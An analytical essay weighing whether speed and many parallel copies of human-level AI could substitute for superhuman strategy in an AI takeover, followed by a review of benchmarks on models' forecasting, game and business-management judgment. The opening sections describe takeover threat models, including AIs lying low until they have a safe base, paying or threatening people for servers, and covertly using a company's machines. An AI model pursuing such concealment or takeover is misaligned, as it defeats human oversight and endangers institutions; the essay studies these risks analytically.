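# Speed, parallel copies and human-level judgment as substitutes for superhuman AI strategy

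## What is the argument that AI would not need superhuman strategy?

The substitution argument holds that an AI could overpower governments, companies and other institutions without better-than-human strategy. An AI with only the judgment of a competent human strategist might still beat its opponents, because it thinks faster than they do and its operators can run many copies of it at once. The best-known arguments that AI could overpower institutions start instead from superintelligence, an AI that thinks far better than any human, so much of the debate is about whether anyone can build one.

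Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes, sets out two arguments that AI could defeat humanity. The first, which is the usual one, rests on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers". An AI with these could design a still better AI, hack software across the world, manipulate people, develop weapons that overpower armies and make plans that no person could imagine. The second assumes AIs with only roughly human abilities. Karnofsky argues that they could come to outnumber people and command more resources, which would give them the advantage if they coordinated against humanity.

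Karnofsky starts from one AI system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Developing such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the machines that trained it could afterwards run hundreds of millions of copies, by his estimate. The population then grows as the AIs earn money to buy or rent more hardware and do research that lets the same hardware run more AIs. Karnofsky thinks their "virtual economy" could before long be at least as big as the human one.

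Karnofsky grants that people could make life harder for the AIs by switching off servers, but he expects a large population of AIs to find a way around this. They might pay, persuade or threaten people to rent servers and property for them, or appear to do a company's work while using its machines for something else. Until they had a safe base, they would mostly behave themselves, much as a restless population avoids isolated, doomed attacks on its government until it sees a real chance of winning.

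Karnofsky's case rests on numbers, resources and coordination, not on faster thinking. He asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" the AIs all want to overthrow humanity, and leaves the question of why they would to later essays. The least supported step is the last one, from an AI population as large as humanity's to a victory over humanity. He calls his account of that step speculative and supports it with an analogy. If a huge and growing number of highly skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilization over the Internet, he argues, people would be right to worry. That worry would be justified, but it doesn't show that the attack would succeed.

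### Where the argument sits among Bostrom's three forms

Most of this debate uses terms from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes three ways a mind, or a group of minds, could surpass ours. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's October 2014 summary of the relevant chapter, describes them.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but so much faster that the outside world seems very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. It does best on tasks that can be split into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organizes them better. Size alone does not make a group superintelligent, because Bostrom requires its overall performance to far exceed that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice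 cannot, whether or not it is faster at the tasks they can do. Bostrom compares this difference to the one between humans and other animals.

The substitution argument relies on speed and on collective size, and does without quality. Karnofsky's version relies on collective size alone.

Speeding up one mind is not equivalent to adding more minds. The reading group's notes illustrate this with the task of finding a fact on the Internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner than one, because the task does not divide well. The notes infer that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can do, at least as well, except perhaps when the group combines people with different knowledge and approaches. Copies of a single model would benefit little from this exception, because they differ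 unusually little from one another.

Bostrom also holds that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so all three have the same "indirect reach". Fast and numerous AIs could therefore do the research that leads to a quality superintelligence, which then wins by out-thinking everyone, as in many takeover stories. That is a different argument, because it relies on a superhuman strategist. The strict substitution argument has to work without such a strategist, whether or not one is built later.

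### The premises

Strategic judgment is skill at choosing long-run courses of action under uncertainty and against others who respond. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a forum post on which AI abilities matter most, gives a fair idea of the skills involved: predicting how individuals and groups will behave; persuading, delegating and building coalitions; and planning and gathering resources over years while adjusting the plan as things change. The post associates these skills with leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen.

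Human-level means about as good as a competent professional at the task, which is well short of the best person alive. No real system will match people evenly across tasks. *Can the AI afford to wait*, another forum essay, raises the possibility that the least capable AI able to take over would still be below human level at many cognitive tasks and far above it at others, as language models already are. The substitution argument concerns the level of strategic judgment, so it still covers an AI with superhuman programming skill and a professional's sense of strategy.

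A copy is one running instance of a trained model. All copies share the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, but each may have its own instructions and information.

The argument then has six premises.

1. The AI's strategic judgment is human-level. Faced with a strategic choice, it does about as well as a professional would, and it is wrong about as often.
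2. It learned that judgment mostly from human text. Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, begin by learning to predict what people have written. If strategy is among the skills they absorb this way, nobody has to invent a new method to satisfy the first premise. The same origin is a reason to expect no more than human-level judgment, since imitation does not obviously carry a model past the people it imitates.
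3. Copies think faster than people. A copy can weigh more options, or go over the same option more often, before an opponent has moved.
4. Very many copies can run at once. The limit is hardware, which speed also uses up. *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, an essay on the pace of AI progress, illustrates the exchange: computing power that could run 10 million AIs at human speed could instead run 1 million at ten times that speed, or 100,000 at a hundred times.
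5. Copies can pool their judgment and act together. Pooling means that many copies consider the same question and combine their answers. Acting together means that they divide up a plan and carry out the parts without getting in each other's way. A group could be good at the second and gain nothing from the first.
6. Institutions cannot answer in kind. Governments and companies deliberate slowly and cannot duplicate their best people. They can, however, use AI themselves, and the premise holds only if such AI-assisted opponents also fail to close the gap. Karnofsky's reply to hopes of a balance of power is that it gives no protection if the AIs on every side are willing to coordinate with one another.

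The argument is about what a large population of fast AIs could do, whether they pursue their own aims or carry out the orders of a government, a company or a faction. Whether any person or AI would try to use these abilities is a separate question with its own literature.

The argument needs all six premises to reach its strongest conclusion, which is that AI built by present methods, with no better grasp of strategy than a professional has, could outmaneuver institutions across the board, including those that use AI and see the contest coming. Without the second premise, the argument still holds for any AI that reaches human-level strategy, however it was built, but it gives no reason to expect present methods to produce one.

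Weaker conclusions need fewer premises. In a contest that ends within hours or days, such as a cyberattack or a round of bargaining, a single fast AI might prevail over people who have no time to think. That conclusion needs only the first, third and sixth premises. Karnofsky's scenario uses the first, fourth, fifth and sixth. The claim that a mass of human-level AIs would collectively amount to a superintelligence uses the first, third, fourth and fifth. It doesn't cover opponents, who, unlike research problems, can adapt, conceal their plans or refuse to take part, so it leaves open whether the AIs would win a contest.

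One conclusion depends almost entirely on the sixth premise. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (March 2026), Ihor Kendiukhov argues that writers on AI takeover tend to assume a reasonably competent civilization, so they have to imagine a very capable AI to defeat it. He asks what AIs only slightly above human level in relevant fields could do to a civilization that responds badly. In his examples, officials order a laboratory to drop its safety measures, people openly help a visibly hostile AI because it pays or excites them, and those in power play down early warnings, even deaths. His evidence for such incompetence is a handful of embarrassing incidents at technology companies. These suggest something about those companies but are weaker evidence of how states behave once they see a serious threat. He also observes that several well-known takeover stories, otherwise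 very different, treat replication and parallel work as the AI's decisive advantage.

### Who holds versions of it now

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes a widely read version of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He describes "powerful AI" that could run as millions of copies on the resources used to train it, an estimate he bases on the computing clusters projected for about 2027. Each copy would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the response time of the physical world or of other software might limit it. The copies could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular jobs. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

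He asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a country of 50 million such people appears, able to take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. He thinks the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, by military means or through influence and control. He does not think it inevitable, or even probable from first principles, that AI would make that choice. He also sees a danger in a dictator or a rogue company directing the country.

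Speed and numbers are central to Amodei's picture, but he also stipulates that each instance is smarter than a Nobel laureate across most relevant fields. People often cite his essay as though it relied only on speed and numbers. In the thought experiment, each instance is far more capable than any living statesman, which makes it a quality superintelligence or close to one. The essay therefore supports the third and fourth premises as a statement of what one leading developer expects, but it does not address whether ordinary judgment would be enough.

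*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to arguing that speed and parallel copies could substitute for superhuman strategy. This Google DeepMind report, first published in June 2026, asks how AI might develop after reaching human level. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time. The report then imagines millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's systems. It "seems hard to argue", the report says, that this would fall short of the step from AGI to ASI, even though each instance might be no better than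 a person.

They also consider what happens if individual systems stop improving near human level while computing power keeps growing. Millions of instances could then divide up hard problems and organize themselves into companies and markets. These organizations might be superhuman even if none of their members were.

This is a judgment of plausibility, though, and the same researchers hedge it. They note that running more instances doesn't make any of them more intelligent. They leave open how much a group of near-identical instances gains beyond the ability to work in parallel, and they suggest that the kinds of problem a group can tackle at all matter most. Their benchmark is also a team solving a problem with no opponent. And they compare each instance to the median person, a lower standard than a competent strategist, so a system could count as AGI by their definition and still fail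 the first premise.

Others who take AI takeover seriously think this argument focuses on the wrong thing. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* puts the critical threshold at agents better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action, and argues that existential risk arrives no sooner than strategically human-level agents and probably soon after them. A commenter on the post doubted that such agents would have much of an edge at first, because the humans facing them would be using other AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to be lethal, give numbers a minor role because they think AI can become so much more capable than any person that it would not need the equivalent of a civilization. Even so, in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they expect that once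 AIs could take over with a million instances running, a million will soon be running. They also caution against counting copies as if they were citizens, because an AI instance is unlikely ever to be much like an individual human.

Even if AI has the speed and scale the argument assumes, it has two possible weaknesses. Copies of one model may make the same mistakes on the same questions, in which case a million copies could be no more accurate than a few independent judges. A model that learned strategy by imitating human writing may also lack what strategists know but never write down, and may have difficulty developing concepts that people haven't already formed.

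## How well do current models judge strategic questions?

The substitution argument assumes that an AI's strategic judgment is about as good as a competent professional's. But strategy takes several skills. A strategist has to judge which of several options will turn out best, choose moves against an opponent who is trying to anticipate them, and run an organization for months or years while early decisions continue to help or hurt it. Researchers usually test language models on one of these skills at a time, and a model that does well at one can do badly at another.

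### Judging which option will turn out best

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked models, managers and investors to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public helps fund products not yet on the market. All the projects launched after the models' training data ended. The researchers collected the predictions from October 31 to November 2, 2025, while fundraising was still under way, and archived them publicly before the results came in. The models therefore could not have seen the outcomes in training, which is the main worry when a model does well on old business cases.

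All the judges read the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which GPT-5 wrote from the campaign pages, leaving out the product's name and the money raised so far. Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons, and the researchers ranked the projects by how many they won. The 346 managers, recruited online, made three comparisons each, together covering the same 870, and the researchers pooled their answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on paper and on camera, without AI or a search engine.

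The researchers scored each ranking with Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. Write d for the number of places between a project's predicted rank and its actual rank, and n for the number of projects. If there are no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation equals 1 when the two orderings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Because the formula squares the gap between each project's two ranks, one large miss lowers the correlation more than several small ones that add up to the same distance. With 30 projects, a correlation of 0.74 means a typical miss of about six places, and 0.45 means about nine. A random ordering would typically miss by about twelve.

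Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 0.74, and most versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71. The three investors scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the managers' pooled ranking scored 0.19. On a sample this small, any score under about 0.31 could be luck, so neither the managers nor the weakest investor did demonstrably better than chance.

The gap between the best model and the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05). The paper gives two figures for the share of project pairs that this investor ranked correctly, 60% in its introduction and discussion and 67% in its detailed results, compared with 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The investor's correlation of 0.45 fits the 67% figure better, which makes the model's lead smaller. The posted text is a draft dated February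 3, 2026, marked not for citation without permission, so the numbers may still change.

Finding the few big winners matters more to an investor than ranking every project correctly. One project here raised about $482,000, more than a third of the total for all 30. So Csaszar and colleagues also measured what share of the money raised by the five most successful projects went to projects in each judge's top five. The managers' pooled ranking, though poor across the whole field, captured 85%, about as much as the better models. The best investor captured 50%.

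On this evidence, the best models have at least human-level judgment at one task, predicting which of several options strangers will favor over the next few weeks from a short, tidy description of each. The human comparison group was fairly weak. The managers were taking an online survey for $7.50 and a chance of a bonus, and the investors were students or recent graduates, though with substantial experience in finance or consulting. A professional who could call the founders and look at a prototype might do better. The projects also didn't react to predictions, whereas a competitor would.

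### Forecasting events in the wider world

Forecasting tournaments test similar judgment on a much wider range of questions and against stronger human competitors. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the best-known benchmark, ForecastBench. It keeps adding questions on politics, finance and other subjects, and compares models with the general public and with superforecasters, people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate. Such predictions are often scored with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

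Early models forecast clearly worse than superforecasters and roughly as well as the public. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives older ForecastBench scores, where lower is better, of 0.096 for superforecasters and about 0.121 for the public. The best models of that time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast on market questions and 0.136 when they couldn't.

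The gap then closed faster than forecasters of AI progress had expected. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 extrapolation by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger that put parity with superforecasters around late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity on ForecastBench, meaning that their results were statistically indistinguishable from those of skilled human forecasters. On September 5 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan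 Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) treats such results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. That caution carries some weight because it comes from a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies competing in the cup, and so has an interest in the opposite conclusion. The winners are also specialized systems, which startups build by combining models from several developers, adding data that the public models can't easily reach, and rerunning old questions to see which instructions would have worked best. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

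Part of the models' success at forecasting may come from doing more research rather than from better judgment. The *Tetlock Among the Machines* essay describes an AI agent that read Amharic election results in official Ethiopian documents for one question and watched Vatican newsletters for another. Its writer says a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, so it can base almost every step on historical frequencies where a person would have to guess. He still thinks human judgment is generally better, but he now believes forecasting depends on it less than he once thought. If he is right, parity with humans in a forecasting tournament already includes some of the advantage that the substitution argument attributes to speed, and it overstates how good a model's judgment is at equal effort.

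Forecasting results also don't measure much of what a strategist needs. Forecasters answer questions that someone else chose, and most of those questions resolve within months. A strategist wants to know what will happen if the company cuts its prices or the government imposes sanctions. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on such conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told the blog they thought AIs were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and wouldn't guess whether AIs were better or worse than an average smart person.

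Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a strategist, who needs to know what an action would cause. For example, a recession may be more likely if a certain party wins an election only because voters turn to that party when the economy is already weak. Astral Codex Ten lists causal forecasting among the open problems.

Forecasting further ahead is also harder, for people as well as models. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times article, found that superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. The most important plans in a contest between institutions often run for years, and the tournaments provide little evidence of anyone's skill at that range.

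Companies are selling the forecasts to decision-makers anyway. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the British startup Mantic gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its sector and has worked for the British government. Its cofounder says that the most advanced systems can also write their own questions about the future. Choosing which questions to ask would be a step from forecasting toward strategy, but the article gives no measure of how well the systems do it.

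### Choosing moves against an opponent

In a contest, each side's best move depends on what the other does, and both sides know this. The classic game Colonel Blotto isolates this problem. *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) frames the game as an election in which two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states without seeing the other's plan. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, a tie splits it, and the candidate with more states wins the match.

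No single plan beats all others. If one player spreads the trips evenly, about eleven to a state, the other can abandon one state, put twelve or thirteen trips into each of the rest and win nearly all of them. That plan can be beaten by abandoning two states, and so on down to five states, the smallest majority of nine. The plans that did best in the experiment concentrated on about five states and still sent a few trips to the other four, which picks up states that the opponent has left empty. The winner of the first two tournaments, for example, sent 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13 trips.

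More than 200 volunteers entered the tournaments in the autumn of 2025. In the first, only people played, and every plan met every other plan once. The second added one plan from each of a set of popular models. The third pitted 207 human plans against 207 model plans. Human plans took the top ten places in both tournaments that included models. In the third, the average human plan won 4.63 states per match, and the average model plan won 4.37.

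The models' plans were more predictable. In the balanced tournament, 27% of them were close to an even split, against 7% of the human plans, and 85% of the models' numbers ended in 0, 1 or 2. Opponents could in principle exploit these habits, because anyone who guesses a number in this game can beat it by one trip. Dagaev and colleagues conclude that the models relied on stock templates, while people used rules of thumb that suited the game better.

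The headline result combines models of very different quality, including some with only a billion or so parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. Every plan in the third tournament played 413 matches for one point each, so the average across all plans was 206.5 points. Based on the published scores for each model, the average model plan earned about 175 points, which leaves about 238 for the average human plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, xAI's Grok 4 about 291, GPT-5 about 277 and OpenAI's o3 about 268. The leading models of late 2025 comfortably beat the average volunteer, but the best volunteers beat all of them, with a top score of 357.

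The volunteers weren't professional strategists either. Their median age was 23, nearly half were students, and the prizes were a popular-science book and a lunch with one of the researchers. Beating this field on average is a stronger result than Dagaev and colleagues' title suggests, but it doesn't show that the models match a professional. The game also has only one round, so nobody could respond to an opponent's move, and the human players barely changed their plans from one tournament to the next. The game tests whether a player can anticipate a crowd, which is a narrower skill than adjusting to a particular rival over time.

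In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), six models received the same briefings and menus of actions that groups of MBA students had received in four crisis exercises. The exercises covered the Middle East, the rivalry between the United States and China over Taiwan, the Arctic, and a large American wildfire. Each group played a country or organization and chose one economic, one security and one political action from lists of three to six. After discussing the results, the groups in every exercise except the wildfire chose again, which allowed them to adjust.

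In the first round the models picked the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, with Gemini and Claude closest. In the second round agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, which is about chance level, since a player choosing at random from three to six options would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. Part of the drop may have occurred because the wildfire exercise, where agreement was highest, had no second round, so it raised only the first-round figures.

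Nobody scored whether any choice worked, so the students' choices are not a standard of good strategy, and a model could disagree with every student and still have better judgment. The models' explanations are a little more informative. They focused on stability, cooperation and reducing risk, with little reasoning about how to defeat an adversary, although another model labeled them and people checked only a sample of the labels. In contrast, Solopova and colleagues describe a 2026 simulation by Payne in which models playing the leaders of opposing sides in a nuclear crisis deceived each other and reasoned about what the other side believed. Payne's crisis ran over many turns with models on both sides, while the students' exercises were framed as classroom work and offered fixed sets of options. A model's willingness to think like an opponent probably depends a good deal on the situation.

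Neither study tests a current model against a professional over repeated rounds in which each side responds to the other. It is therefore plausible that the best models have human-level judgment against opponents, but this has not been shown for any model.

### Running an organization over time

Managing a company involves difficulties that a single judgment doesn't. Costs come before benefits, information is partial, and a mistake in the second month may not show until the sixth. Several groups have built simulated companies to test whether models can handle these difficulties.

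*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts a model in charge of an imaginary software company for 500 simulated days, starting with a million dollars and no customers. Each week the model can set prices, buy advertising, fund research, negotiate with large clients and write programs to analyze the company's records. The simulator hides what customers think and want, so the model has to infer it from cancellations, sales and complaints on social media. A competitor keeps raising customers' expectations, partly in response to the model's improvements. If cash falls below zero, the company goes bankrupt and the run ends.

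Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Only three models finished with more than the $1 million they started with, and only in their best runs: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with $12.6 million, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. A simple fixed policy that uses no language model finished with $15.8 million, more than any of the models. It sets prices once, concentrates its spending on a few groups of customers and adjusts capacity to recent use.

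Losing to that policy is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it may seem, because the researchers found it by trying many versions in the simulator and keeping the best. It was in effect fitted to this market over many runs. The results include no human players, so they can't show whether a competent manager would have done better than the models. The models still have a lot of room for improvement, since the researchers loosely estimate that a perfect player could finish with about $2.2 billion.

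The stronger models behaved recognizably like managers. Claude Fable 5 kept revising its plan late into the run, spent 88% of its development money on improvements for specific groups of customers and wrote contingency plans. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also predicted their own cash four weeks ahead far better than models that went bankrupt early. But the same model could succeed or fail from an identical start. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in one of its three runs and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. An adviser that is right about as often as a professional would be useful, but one that bankrupts the company two times in three is much riskier, even if its average result looks good.

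Some results also depend on the software around the model. When Chen and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the developers' own coding tools, the models took far fewer actions per simulated day and did worse. When the test was shortened to 50 days, no model finished with more cash than it started with. That weakens the idea that they fail only because the task is long, although a young company that invests in growth might well have less cash after 50 days.

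In *CEO-Bench* the rival is a formula. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) has adaptive rivals, with eight models each running a company in the same market for 500 simulated days. To measure each model's contribution, the researchers also replaced the models one at a time with a fixed rule, keeping the company and economic conditions the same. Three of the eight models made a profit on average. Starting with $500,000 in cash, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made about $117,000, GPT-5.6 Sol about $98,000 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max about $8,000. The rule lost $47,000 on average, less than each of the other five models.

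The comparison with the rule also suggested how the two leaders made their money. On average, rivals did better against Astra than against the rule, and worse against Sol. Sol captured more consumer orders, partly by spending more on marketing and capacity, and on average its rivals lost more revenue than they saved by cutting back. Astra kept trimming its stock and unused capacity, and its rivals' spending fell by more than their revenue. Yan and colleagues offer these as hypotheses about the causes. The overall ranking stayed the same when they averaged three repetitions under one set of economic conditions, although some models swapped places within single repetitions. Astra and Sol earned a positive average return in every repetition. No person ran a company here either, so Astra's lead shows only that it manages better than other models and one fixed rule.

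Other simulators give similarly mixed results. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a model runs a startup for a simulated year, hiring staff and choosing contracts while some clients act in bad faith. Only three of 12 models consistently finished with more than the $200,000 they started with, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged $1.27 million. Failures included taking on too many jobs at once. Results were more encouraging in *FM-Bench* (2026), where a model manages a football club for twenty simulated seasons. The best, Claude Fable 5, scored about 95% as high as an oracle, a reference player with privileged information about the game. Every leading model survived all twenty seasons, while scripts that played without looking at the results did not.

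A different benchmark, also named CEO-Bench, tests whether models can reconcile colleagues who disagree, which the simulators mostly skip. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 13 scenarios in which the chiefs of finance, technology, operations and marketing recommend different ways to move money between divisions. All the models were good at producing a plan that obeyed the rules. They were weakest at matching the size of the change to the company's situation, and they often followed a single adviser, made cautious choices when the signals conflicted or forgot earlier decisions. The models were mostly small, each ran once per scenario, and the scoring rules reflect the researchers' own view of good management. The results are weak evidence about the best systems, but it would be worth testing those for the same failures.

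Csaszar and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Allen and McDonald in which language models outperformed human decision-makers in a stylized business strategy simulation with well-defined payoffs. Dai and colleagues cite that study and another from 2026 to support the claim that leading models write coherent business strategies but struggle to adapt, respond to competitors and take a distinctive position. The two descriptions are compatible if the simulation rewarded solid play and seldom punished predictability. A simulation with fixed payoffs can also favor whoever works out the rules fastest, which is a narrower advantage than judgment in a market where the rules change.

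The managerial evidence suggests that the newest models can keep a simulated company alive and profitable at least some of the time, and in *CEO Arena* two of them did so consistently. It is still unclear whether this is human-level performance, because the larger simulators score models against fixed rules, oracles and one another rather than against people.

### How much does model generation explain?

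On the same test, newer models usually do better, sometimes much better. The table uses Chen and colleagues' results to compare successive versions from the same developer. Each model had three runs, and the best run is the one that ended with the most cash.

| Earlier and later model | Earlier model's best run | Later model's best run | Average days survived, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | $33,000 | $11.3 million | 401, then 294 |
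| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | $71,000 | $2.4 million | 414, then 378 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 | $38,000 | $64,000 | 419, then 471 |
| GLM 5.1, GLM 5.2 | bankrupt | $54,000 | 156, then 377 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash | bankrupt | $75,000 | 137, then 500 |

Every later version's best run beat the earlier version's best. In the two pairs that gained the most money, though, the later model survived for fewer days on average, perhaps because it took larger risks. Three runs are too few to settle this. In *CEO Arena*, where the market and the rules are different, GPT-5.6 Sol never went bankrupt in 24 runs.

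Newer or larger models do not reliably rank higher. In *CEO Arena*, the lighter DeepSeek V4 Flash beat its larger sibling, V4 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 5 came next to last, below a fixed rule and two "Flash" models built to be fast and cheap. In the Kickstarter study, a small version of Google's open Gemma model outperformed one several times its size, and Claude models finished near the bottom among the models despite scoring well on most standard tests. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level reasoning, predicted which models would do well in the Kickstarter study, while scores on tests of general knowledge and programming did not. But that pattern rests on 19 models, and when the researchers repeated the tournament with 26 new projects, the models' ranking correlated only moderately with the original (0.54).

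Model generation also can't explain why models did better in the venture tournament and people did better in the Blotto tournament. Both used models available in autumn 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among the models in each. Much of the difference comes from whom the researchers compared. Csaszar and colleagues compared the best model with three investors and one pooled group of managers. Dagaev and colleagues entered a mix of strong and weak models against more than 200 people and looked at who finished in the top ten. A group of 200 people is far more likely to include an excellent player than a group of three. In both studies, the best models beat the typical human entrant.

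The clearest gains between model generations are in forecasting, where models went from the level of the general public to that of expert forecasters in about two years, on a benchmark that included both groups throughout. The Blotto tournament did not include GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, the two models that did best against adaptive rivals in *CEO Arena*, so its result is about a year out of date as evidence about the best current models. A rerun would take little work, and the human plans that beat the models in 2025 are already on file.

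## What can a model learn about strategy from human writing, and what is missing from it?

The second premise of the substitution argument is that a model learns human-level strategic judgment mostly from human text. If that is right, it explains where much of the ability shown in the forecasting and management tests comes from. It also suggests that a model may not learn what people left out of their writing.

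### How next-word training teaches strategy

In the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Developers split a huge collection of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token the writer used. The penalty for each guess is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.22 for a probability of 80% and 1.61 for 20%.

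Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, cite an estimate that the models of early 2024 trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Reading that much would take a person more than 164,000 years at 150 words a minute without a break.

Predicting some texts well requires some knowledge of strategy, even though this procedure is not specific to strategy. For example, an account of a price war might break off just before the rival responds. A model that has learned only grammar can produce a fluent next sentence, but it will often be the wrong one. The model will do better if its weights also capture how price cuts affect profits, how long a company can run at a loss, and what proud managers tend to do when cornered. Histories, memoirs, court records, business cases and negotiation manuals contain millions of such passages.

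Training on human writing rewards a model for predicting what the writer wrote, whether or not the writer was a good strategist. To continue a deluded general's memo accurately, a model has to reproduce the delusion. When someone asks the model for advice, its answer therefore depends heavily on what people usually write in reply to similar questions.

Some researchers think human writing contains most of what a strategist needs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim tested this with a startup accelerator and a startup competition, and found that the models of that time could write and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. They attribute this to the information in the training text about consumers, competitors and strategy itself. Felin and Holweg wrote partly to dispute that conclusion.

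### What the written record leaves out

Professional strategists learn from books, but also from years of practice, from colleagues, and from unpublished internal documents. Public text covers these other sources poorly.

Some skill is never written down because the people who have it can't describe it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. An experienced negotiator may sense that the other side is about to give way but, when asked how they could tell, give a reason they thought of only afterwards.

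A model can learn a skill that nobody can explain, as long as the record shows people using it. Chess players can't fully explain their moves, but the written record of a game contains every position and every choice, and a model can learn from those. Strategic decisions rarely leave so complete a record, and the missing part is mostly the situation as the decision maker saw it. A historian can report that a chief executive sold a division in March, but can seldom report everything she knew when she decided, which other offers she turned down, or how the buyer sounded on the phone.

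Felin and Holweg draw a related contrast between written language, which people plan and edit, and speech, which people use to coordinate and get things done. They use it to explain why children and models learn language differently. The contrast also matters for strategy, because people make many strategic decisions in conversation.

Other knowledge is missing because someone hid it. During the Second World War, British codebreakers read many of Germany's encrypted messages, and the government kept this secret until the 1970s. For about thirty years, historians had to explain Allied decisions without knowing what some commanders had known. Their readers could easily have mistaken decisions based on intercepted messages for bold instinct. The plans that people guard most closely tend to depend on surprise or deception, so secrecy removes the examples that would be most useful in a contest.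 Occasionally an organization's internal records do become public. American regulators published the emails of the energy company Enron, for example, but only after it had collapsed.

Failures are also underrepresented in published writing. Suppose 100 companies stake everything on a single product, and 10 succeed and 90 close. Journalists and business schools write up nine of the successes but only nine of the failures, because few people care about a company that closed early. A reader of those 18 cases would conclude that the strategy works half the time, when it works one time in ten. Reading more from the same sources would not correct this. Crowdfunding is a partial exception, since failed campaigns stay online next to successful ones, and this may have helped the models that ranked Kickstarter projects so well.

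Even when people write up their failures and successes, they usually know how things turned out. Once people know an outcome, they overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. They leave out doubts and describe lucky guesses as foresight. This is a problem for next-word training because a model can learn to predict outcomes from clues that weren't available when the decision was made. For example, a historian who knows that an invasion failed might call the plan overconfident on the first page, and the model can predict the failure from that word. Newspapers, diaries and forecasts from before the event don't have this flaw, but in most libraries, later accounts of a famous decision far outnumber them.

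Finally, opponents can read what the model has read. Advice to keep an army supplied or a company funded stays useful even when everyone knows it, but other strategies work only while the other side doesn't expect them. A trading rule that exploits a mispriced stock, for example, tends to stop making money once enough investors follow it. In the Colonel Blotto tournaments, the models lost ground partly because they relied on familiar templates. An AI's opponent can also ask the same model what it would do.

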